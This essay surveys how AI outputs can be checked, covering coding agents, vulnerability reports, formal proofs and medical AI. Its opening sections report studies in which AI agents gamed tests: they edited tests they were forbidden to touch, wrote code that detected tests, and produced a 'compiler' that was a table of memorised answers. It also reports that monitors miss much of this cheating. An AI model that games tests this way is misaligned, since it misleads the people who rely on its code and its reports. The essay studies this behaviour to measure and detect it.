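Tests become less informative when the author of the code can see them and works to pass them. An AI agent may run the same tests hundreds of times and keep whatever code passes. A human programmer could cheat on tests too, but would usually have to answer to the colleagues who later relied on the code.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models do this by altering the tests for ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written requirement, so that an honest solution would fail. For example, the requirement might ask for a function that recognises primes, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. They told the models to follow the requirement, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any model that passed the altered tests had therefore violated the requirement.

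GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks that involved large projects with many files, but only 2.9% of the small, self-contained ones. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned the answer needed to pass.

Fairly simple measures reduced cheating. On one set of small tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but on the large projects a similar change cut it only from 66% to 54%. Giving the model an explicit way to stop and ask for a person lowered the rate on the large projects further, to 9%. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the models also did worse on the original tasks.

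Contradictory tests are unusual in practice. More often, the tests are correct but incomplete, which is the case Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied in *SpecBench*. They gave agents 30 large programs to write, ranging from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately. A hidden suite tested whether the features worked in combination, which was also part of the written requirement. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in a single query.

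Zhao and colleagues define the gap for a program c as

$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{val}}(c) - s_{\text{test}}(c),$$

where the first term is the share of visible tests it passes and the second the share of hidden ones. Nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The hidden results differed enormously, and the gap tended to grow with the size of the program. For programs under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 percentage points. For programs over 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning that the code passed every visible test and no hidden one. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

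Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which seems too strong. An honest programmer can also write features that work separately and fail together. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as one would expect if ordinary mistakes caused much of the gap. The program fails either way, so the distinction matters little for deciding whether to use it, but a great deal for deciding whether to trust the model with other work, because a table of memorised answers, unlike an ordinary mistake, is hard to produce by accident.

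*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists a case in which an agent shaped its changes to Carbon, a library for handling dates, around the settings in a visible test. That test can't show whether the patch works for everyone or only under those settings. A reviewer learns more from a few new tests than from rerunning the old ones, but the new tests lose much of their value once the agent has seen the results and revised its code to pass them.

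### What AI reviewers add

OpenAI trained an early AI reviewer, CriticGPT, on code that people had deliberately added bugs to. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) reported that on code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer false ones.

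AI systems have since become much better at finding flaws. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, the share of known vulnerabilities that models could find rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Models can also match people at some narrower parts of a review. Barnett used a model to judge whether a later change fixed an earlier pull request, and it agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

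Detecting deliberate cheating is harder. Zhong and colleagues showed AI monitors the records of successful cheating. The monitors caught 86–89% of cases on the small tasks but only 42–65% on the large projects, where people most need help.

A detection rate also means little without the false alarm rate. Suppose one patch in a hundred involves cheating, and a monitor catches 65% of those but also flags 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 patches, it would correctly flag 65 and wrongly flag 495. Only about one alarm in nine would be real, and reviewers would soon ignore the monitor.

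The best AI reviews supply an input that makes the program fail. A reviewer can confirm the failure by running the program on that input, without trusting the AI or following its reasoning. An objection such as "this design will be hard to maintain" cannot be checked this way.

### Why a fix is harder to check than a flaw

In the server example, a report of the flaw needs to include only the input "request 20 bytes from position 90". This input is a certificate that the flaw exists, because anyone who can run the server can confirm that it returns 10 bytes too many, even if they would never have found the mistake themselves.

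A programmer or an AI model might fix the server by making it refuse any request for which position + length is more than 100. The server now refuses the reported request, because 90 + 20 = 110, and all the old tests still pass. But the fix is incomplete if the server stores these numbers in 32 bits, where the largest possible value is 4,294,967,295 and the count then starts again at 0. A request for 10 bytes from position 4,294,967,290 gives a sum of 4, so the server accepts it and reads far outside the message.

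Only about one random request in 43 million gets past the new check in this way, so a million random tests would have about a 2% chance of finding one. An experienced reviewer might think of this case because it is a classic mistake. But the claim that the fix is complete covers every request, and no failing input can prove it.

AI models often write fixes of this kind. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious, recent vulnerabilities under a range of conditions. Both models had low success rates. They often blocked only some routes to the flaw, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Some patches also subtly changed what the program did. Newer models may do better, but their patches would still be hard to check. To count as a success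 in this study, a patch had to block every *known* way of exploiting the flaw, but nobody could test it against unknown ones.

Even confirming a flaw can take judgement. A failing input shows that the program misbehaves, but not that an attacker could benefit. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, lists questions that a maintainer still has to answer, including whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, whether the problem falls outside the project's security commitments, and whether somebody has already reported it.

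In May 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, examined five findings that Anthropic's Mythos model had described as confirmed. After hours of work he accepted one, at low severity. By November he had received 45 more reports from Anthropic and reviewed 34 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of those 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine still awaited a decision.

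### Anthropic's ledger: 217 fixed, 4,866 reported

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its strongest models to find security flaws, on 7 April 2026. The company publishes a ledger of the flaws in open-source software that it has reported or plans to report. On 2 November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats numbers like these as damning for the project.

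The ledger understates the fixes. The dashboard published by Anthropic (2026) gives fuller figures for the same day:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why the two counts differ. The count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which a project has since released a fix, whether or not the maintainers answered the report. The ledger marks only 217 of these as "fixed". Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the reported flaws, rather than 4%.

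The top of the table shows most clearly how hard checking is. The outside firms reproduce each candidate bug and judge whether it is real, and they had reached only about a sixth of the candidates. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. Anyone with the right input can confirm a single crash, but someone has to set up the software, run it and decide what the crash means tens of thousands of times.

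Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the projects had asked for everything. This left some of the checking to maintainers, so Poireault is too generous in describing the unfixed reports as validated flaws. The delay in fixing the flaws in reports sent directly could easily come from checking whether they exist.

It can't explain the whole backlog, though. The firms had already confirmed the other 1,862 flaws before maintainers heard about them. Even if all 629 patches fixed confirmed flaws, at least 1,233 of those flaws would still lack a patch.

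Workload explains much of the rest. Maintainers take about two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, or about 7.5 each. A project that fixed that many one after another would need about 15 weeks, longer than the 90 days maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public. Many reports were also recent. Garrity counted 2,096 reported but unfixed flaws in the ledger in early September, so more than half of the 4,866 listed in November had been added since then.

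KIberblick's much smaller AI-assisted search has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and the projects have fixed 80% of them. Each project received eight reports on average, slightly more than Anthropic's average, so the number of reports from one sender can't be the whole problem. KIberblick attributes its fix rate to checking every finding and including a reproducible demonstration. Its reports may also be older, or its projects less overloaded with reports from other people.

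Most of the difference between 217 and 4,866 seems to come from workload, recent reports and bookkeeping, although the two weeks per fix include some checking too. A maintainer has to confirm that the patch covers every route to the flaw and breaks nothing else, which is the hard part of checking.

VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the reviewed findings were real, because Anthropic has since withdrawn 419 ledger entries and marked 1,654 as duplicates. These numbers are compatible with the 94.2% rate, which includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The rate measures how often a reported bug existed, but maintainers also want to know whether the bug is new and worth their time.

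Severity ratings show the same difference. Claude's ratings matched the outside firms' exactly in 88% of cases. But among the flaws in September's ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The two comparisons use different samples, and maintainers have some interest in playing down flaws in their own projects. They also know how people use the software, which neither Claude nor an outside firm can learn from a crash.

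### Software with a formal proof

A formal proof can establish what tests can't, that a fix covers every input. Write L for the length of the server's message, p for the requested position and n for the requested length. A safe version of the server accepts a request only if n ≤ L and p ≤ L − n. The subtraction can't run below zero, because the server has already checked that n is no larger than L. The theorem to prove is that every byte the server reads, at position p + i for some i < n, lies inside the message:

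$$n \le L \;\wedge\; p \le L - n \;\wedge\; i < n \;\rightarrow\; p + i < L.$$

The proof takes one line. Since i is less than n, p + i is less than p + n, which is at most L. This covers all 2⁶⁴ combinations of position and length, including those where the earlier fix failed. An attempt to prove the earlier fix correct would have failed at the step where the sum wraps around.

Proofs about real programs work in the same way but have many more steps. A tool translates the program into the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. Somebody states what the program should do, a person or an AI model writes the proof, and Lean's kernel checks it. The kernel is the only part that has to be trusted for the proof itself, as de Moura repeats in Lorica's *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026). Anyone relying on the running program also has to trust the translation, the compiler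 and the processor.

Microsoft is using this method on SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. Engineers are rewriting parts of it in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. A tool called Aeneas then translates the Rust code into Lean, where the engineers prove that it computes what the published standard specifies. According to the Lean FRO, Microsoft Research reported on proofs of production algorithms in July 2026. Amazon has Lean proofs for Cedar, its language for access rules, and for code that protects privacy in one of its data services.

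Cryptography suits formal proof unusually well. A mistake in carrying a digit may affect only a tiny fraction of inputs, so tests will probably miss it, and an attacker may be able to search for those inputs. The programs are also fairly short, and their specifications are already public standards that many experts have read.

Until recently, the main obstacle to formally verifying code was the labour of writing proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave AI models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The task sets differed, but Lean's rate was lower partly because Dafny and Verus have automatic solvers that fill in many proof steps.

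Those figures are more than a year old and almost certainly too low for current models. Claude has since written the proof checker con-leche and its consistency proof. Claude worked under close supervision and with an unusually clear requirement, so this doesn't show how often a model would succeed on ordinary business software. But if models can produce millions of lines of formal mathematics, writing the proof will often no longer be the hardest part.

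Someone still has to check the specification. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list of payments, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and an AI model could supply a valid proof that it does. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the same payments as the input. Similar omissions are harder to spot in a long specification, especially if the model that wrote the code also wrote the specification.

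Like an encryption chip, code can meet a specification that covers only its output and still leak secret information. A routine may take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, which lets an attacker who times it learn about the key. A proof that the code follows an encryption standard also doesn't show that the encryption is hard to break. Cryptographers have to judge that separately, and their main evidence is that capable people have tried to break it and failed.

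Most programs have no public standard to follow. Users find out what they want from a program partly by using it, and a maintainer who rejects a patch as confusing is applying a requirement that nobody has written down. For such software, a proof can cover selected properties, such as "no request reads outside its message", while the maintainer judges the rest. Even these partial proofs would help with the backlog in Anthropic's ledger, where reads and writes outside the intended memory are among the most common flaws.

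## Medical images: when a doctor is asked to confirm what the AI sees

A software maintainer can confirm a reported bug by running the program on an input that makes it fail, but a radiologist looking at a spot that an AI system has marked on a mammogram has no comparable test to run. She can decide whether she agrees, but if she could reliably tell by looking, she would have little need for the AI. Whether the patient has cancer usually becomes clear later, from a biopsy or from the patient's later health.

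A fact of this kind, learned independently of the AI, is called the *ground truth* for a reading. Doctors judge single readings as they arrive, mostly without the ground truth, while researchers compare thousands of past readings with it.

### Sex from a retina, race from an X-ray

Some medical outputs are easy to check even though no doctor can reconstruct them. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retina. It predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97, according to the review *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health*. This means that, given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network can tell which is which 97% of the time. Eye doctors knew of no way to tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, but anyone with the patients' records could check the network's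 predictions.

Attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, did little to explain the result. For predictions of sex, they highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula, which are most of what a retinal photograph shows.

Four years later, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Radiologists had widely assumed that this was impossible. The team tested the obvious explanations, and none was sufficient. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave about 0.65. The networks still succeeded when the team removed information about bone density, and usually when only a ninth of the image was kept. They even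 succeeded on images filtered so heavily that a person could no longer make out any anatomy.

A network trained to find disease might infer a patient's race from an image and use it as a shortcut. A radiologist who can't see race in the image would have no way to notice. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often. Researchers can find errors like these by comparing error rates between groups of patients, but not by inspecting X-rays one at a time.

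### One reading today, thousands of readings later

When an AI system flags a mammogram, doctors can take more images and, if the spot still looks suspicious, a biopsy. This costs money and worries the patient, but it normally gives an answer within weeks. When the system finds nothing, there is no particular spot to biopsy. The reading "no cancer" is a universal claim about every part of the breast, and doctors usually learn that it was wrong only when a tumour appears. (Treatment recommendations are harder still, because nobody sees how the same patient would have done on the alternative.)

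Even a careful second look at an image may not reveal a cancer. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) studied 119 women in a Swiss programme whose cancers had appeared between screenings. Radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms and found visible signs of cancer in only 37. They saw nothing abnormal in the other 82, even in hindsight, so no doctor could have been expected to correct an all-clear in those cases by looking at the image.

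Hospitals often rely on the doctor to check each reading, with a rule that a human must confirm whatever the AI reports. Checking a reading means establishing that one patient's result is right, whereas validating a procedure means establishing how often it gives right results across many patients.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

People tend to accept automated recommendations even when other information contradicts them. Researchers first described this *automation bias* in aviation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

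The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 means nothing to report and 5 means very probably cancer. They gave the correct rating this often:

| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers went wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists also departed from the correct suggestions about a fifth of the time. A doctor who checks an AI can therefore do harm as well as good. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, and the doctor is right in a share a of those cases and a share b of the others, then her overall accuracy is

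$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

If the doctor copied the AI every time, her accuracy would be p. Checking improves on that only if the wrong answers she corrects, (1 − p)b, outnumber the right answers she changes to wrong ones, p(1 − a). In the main set of 40, copying would have scored 70%. By this formula, the very experienced readers scored about 71% and the inexperienced about 62%. If a and b stayed the same, even the very experienced readers would do worse than copying once the AI was right more than 72% of the time.

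In practice a and b would change, since doctors presumably behave differently with a system that is wrong 5% of the time than with one that is wrong 30%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, rightly warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The figures also compare mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. Some rating errors are harmless, such as giving a 1 instead of a 2, because both ratings mean that the patient needs no further tests.

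A smaller experiment from 2025 gives some reason for optimism about experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scans "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. With only 30 readings behind each figure, the experiment suggests that experience helps, but it is weaker evidence that experts are immune to the AI's errors.

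### Heatmaps and a biased model

A doctor who can see why an AI reached its conclusion might notice when the reason is bad. This is partly why the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the idea on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

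Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the participants also saw a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray that most influenced the model. For the age-based model, the heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

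Without AI, accuracy was 73.0%. The changes from that baseline, in percentage points, were:

| | No heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.2. This makes it unlikely that heatmaps undo most of the damage from a biased model, though it doesn't show that they are useless.

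A heatmap shows which parts of an image the model relied on, but not what it inferred from them. A doctor who sees a highlighted collarbone has to work out that the model was estimating age, and then that it was using age as a proxy for the diagnosis. Newer models can explain their outputs in sentences, which may make a bad reason easier to spot but may also make it more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent language conveys more confidence than an output deserves, but found no study that directly tested whether this worsens automation bias.

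### Why good advice often fails to help

Radiologists can also trust an AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) reports an experiment that varied what radiologists saw alongside chest X-rays. Seeing the patient's clinical context improved their performance on average, but seeing AI predictions did not. The paper attributes this to radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treating them as independent of their own evidence.

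Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is nine times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it. This brings the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. An AI then reports evidence of the same strength. If its evidence is independent of hers, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the AI was responding to the same shadow, its report adds no new evidence and the chance of disease is still 50%.

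A radiologist who makes both mistakes might count the AI's report as new evidence but give it a strength of only 3, and arrive at 75%. That is too high if the AI responded to the same shadow she did, and too low if it detected something she had missed. The two mistakes don't cancel out in either case, and she usually can't tell which case she is in, because she can't reconstruct the output and so doesn't know what the AI responded to.

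The finding that radiologists underweight AI does not necessarily contradict automation bias, because a doctor can give an AI too little weight on average and still be misled when it is wrong. The experiments also differed. Dratsch and colleagues built up trust in their system and then offered a definite category, whereas Agarwal and colleagues supplied probabilities.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should give most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Two 2026 papers refine this result using data from the same project, but they don't replicate it on new radiologists. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) again finds that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses readings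 of 324 X-rays by 159 radiologists to test a rule that chooses between the AI, an unaided radiologist and an assisted one. When the radiologists' time was free, the rule scored 0.025 higher than the best single option, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is a perfect prediction. When their time was expensive enough, the rule gave every case to the AI.

Newer evidence from ordinary practice suggests that doctors' distrust of AI fades. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

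The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that the radiologists learned how good the system was or that they checked less carefully, and agreement rates don't show which. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but it is a coarse measure that might not reflect a few more missed clots or unnecessary treatments. Doctors look less uniformly gullible in the research from 2025 and 2026 than in the 2023 experiments, but the newer research doesn't show that they can reliably identify an AI's mistakes.

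### The MASAI trial

A hospital can test the whole procedure, doctors included, against the one it would replace, without having to judge each reading. The largest randomised test of this kind in breast screening is MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures in 2021 and 2022. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. This takes a lot of work, because radiologists in screening programmes read hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

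In the other procedure, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The procedure cut their reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

The trial's main measure was *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening, either before the next one or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results, and ecancer gives the counts behind them:

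| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new procedure was not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI-supported procedure passed narrowly, because the upper end of the interval was just below the 20% limit, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

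The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the remaining 65. Others were probably slow-growing tumours that the standard procedure would have caught at the next screening, and some may never have harmed the patient. Without those 65, the AI group's sensitivity would be about 77%. The expert panel thinks the extra cancers are evidence of a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but only later screening rounds can show how many were worth finding early.

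The trial counted the cancers that the radiologists and the AI together found and missed. By that measure, they did at least as well as two radiologists, with little more than half the reading. This result doesn't depend on the radiologists being good at catching the AI's errors, and they may have suffered from automation bias throughout. For a health service deciding how to run its screening, the trial is far better evidence than any number of doctors confirming that the AI's marks look sensible.

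The trial is much less informative about a particular woman. The AI-supported procedure found the 338 cancers but also gave roughly 800 false alarms, so about three in ten of the women it flagged had cancer. Further tests can show which ones. About one in 630 of the women it cleared later had an interval cancer, and the trial provides no way to predict who will.

### A different hospital, a newer version

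A trial's result applies to the procedure and setting it tested. *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare* describes an earlier study that trained models to detect pneumonia on X-rays from three hospital systems. The models did far better on new X-rays from the systems they had trained on than on X-rays from elsewhere. MASAI's AI was trained on a broader set of more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. According to the expert panel, other mammography studies, which were not randomized, have found 17% and 18% more cancers with AI. The benefit is therefore probably not limited to Sweden, though its size may vary.

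Software also changes faster than trials finish. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compares it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but it did no better on interval cancers (44.5%, against 45.0% for the older version). The update seems to be an improvement, but it changes which women get a second reader, and nobody has tested it in a trial like MASAI. A hospital that waited for such a trial would always be using software that is several years old. It can instead run old mammograms with known outcomes through each new version, which is quick but doesn't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores.

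### Do doctors lose the ability to check?

Any procedure that includes a doctor also depends on her skill, which she may lose if the AI does most of the looking. Colonoscopy is a good place to study this because hospitals can switch off the AI systems that mark polyps on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

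*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. In examinations done without it, the detection rate was 28.4% in the three months before the AI arrived (226 of 795) and 22.4% in the three months after (145 of 648). If the AI caused the drop, the doctors became noticeably worse within months at finding what a machine might miss.

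There are good reasons to doubt that it was. The doctors didn't examine the same kinds of patients in both periods. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for everything that may have changed. Doctors with more patients might well have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking, an omission that Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers important.

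In the examinations with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. In a review of 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. The Polish doctors may have become less attentive even with the AI on, but it seems at least as likely that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another possibility, that some earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit because exposure to it had made doctors perform worse in the unaided comparison group.

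A Norwegian trial points the other way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
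|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times their earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A lasting drop as large as the Polish estimate (0.69) is therefore unlikely, though the two studies measured different things. The result for the inexperienced doctors is less reliable because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

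Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Perhaps doctors look less carefully when they expect help, then recover once they know they won't get it. If so, they lose attention more than skill. That would be good news for a hospital whose AI breaks down, but not for one that relies on its doctors to notice what the AI misses while it is running.

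All these doctors learned to do colonoscopies without AI, or at least began without it. Those who train with it from the start may turn out differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who had learned with AI had better results in the examinations they later performed, but the study included only six doctors. Hospitals can test how well their doctors can check the AI, instead of assuming they can because a human signs each report. They can switch the AI off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did, or slip old scans with known outcomes into a radiologist's queue.

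## Treatment recommendations: when the outcome of the alternative is never seen

If an AI system recommends a drug and the patient recovers, nobody can tell from that case whether the advice was good, because the patient might have recovered anyway. If the patient dies, the advice may still have been the best available. A biopsy can settle whether a mammogram showed cancer, but no test shows how the same patient would have done on another treatment.

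Randomised trials solve this problem for groups. Chance decides who gets the treatment, so the two groups are alike on average, and each shows roughly how the other would have done. Suppose 80% of treated patients survive and 70% of untreated ones, in a trial so large that luck hardly matters. For every 100 patients, the treatment saves 10 more than it kills. It might save 10 and kill nobody, or save 30 and kill 20. The trial can't show which of these happened, or which patients were saved.

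Hospitals also want some evidence that a new way of treating patients is safe before they try it, so researchers often start with the records of past patients.

### How the AI Clinician learned to treat sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The right balance between the two is still disputed, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

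In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published *The artificial intelligence clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Their system, the AI Clinician, learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. It worked in four steps:

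1. It divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states, which are groups of similar measurements.
2. It sorted the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 possible treatments per block.
3. It gave each stay a reward if the patient survived and a penalty if the patient died.
4. It calculated which treatment in each state led to the highest expected reward.

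The result is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a treatment to every state. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given, according to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Estimating how well one policy would do from data collected under another is called *off-policy evaluation*. The basic method looks for past patients whose doctors happened to do what the AI would have done, and gives extra weight to those whose treatment was unusual. For N patients with rewards Rₙ, the estimated value of the policy is

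$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here π_e is the probability that the AI's policy chooses treatment a in state s, and π_b is the probability that the doctors do. If the AI always picks the same treatment in a given state, π_e is 1 for that treatment and 0 for the rest.

Suppose a patient stayed for three blocks and the doctors did what the AI would have done each time. For similar patients, doctors make those three choices 50%, 20% and 50% of the time. Only one in 20 similar patients gets that sequence of treatments, so this patient has a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 20 and counts as 20 patients. If the doctors had chosen differently from the AI even once, the weight would be 0 and the patient would not count.

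Most patients drop out of the evaluation because their treatment differed from what the policy recommended. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a policy much like the AI Clinician's and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had received the recommended treatment throughout. Three of the AI Clinician's five creators, including Komorowski, co-wrote this critique.

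The 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 blocks, while the typical patient stayed for 13. If doctors agree with a policy half the time, a patient with 13 blocks has a one in 8,192 chance of matching it throughout, so the patients who match are mainly those with short stays. Even if the 25 had been typical, they would be too few. About 21% of all the patients died, and with 25 patients the margin of error on a death rate like that is about 16 percentage points either way, far larger than any plausible benefit from better dosing.

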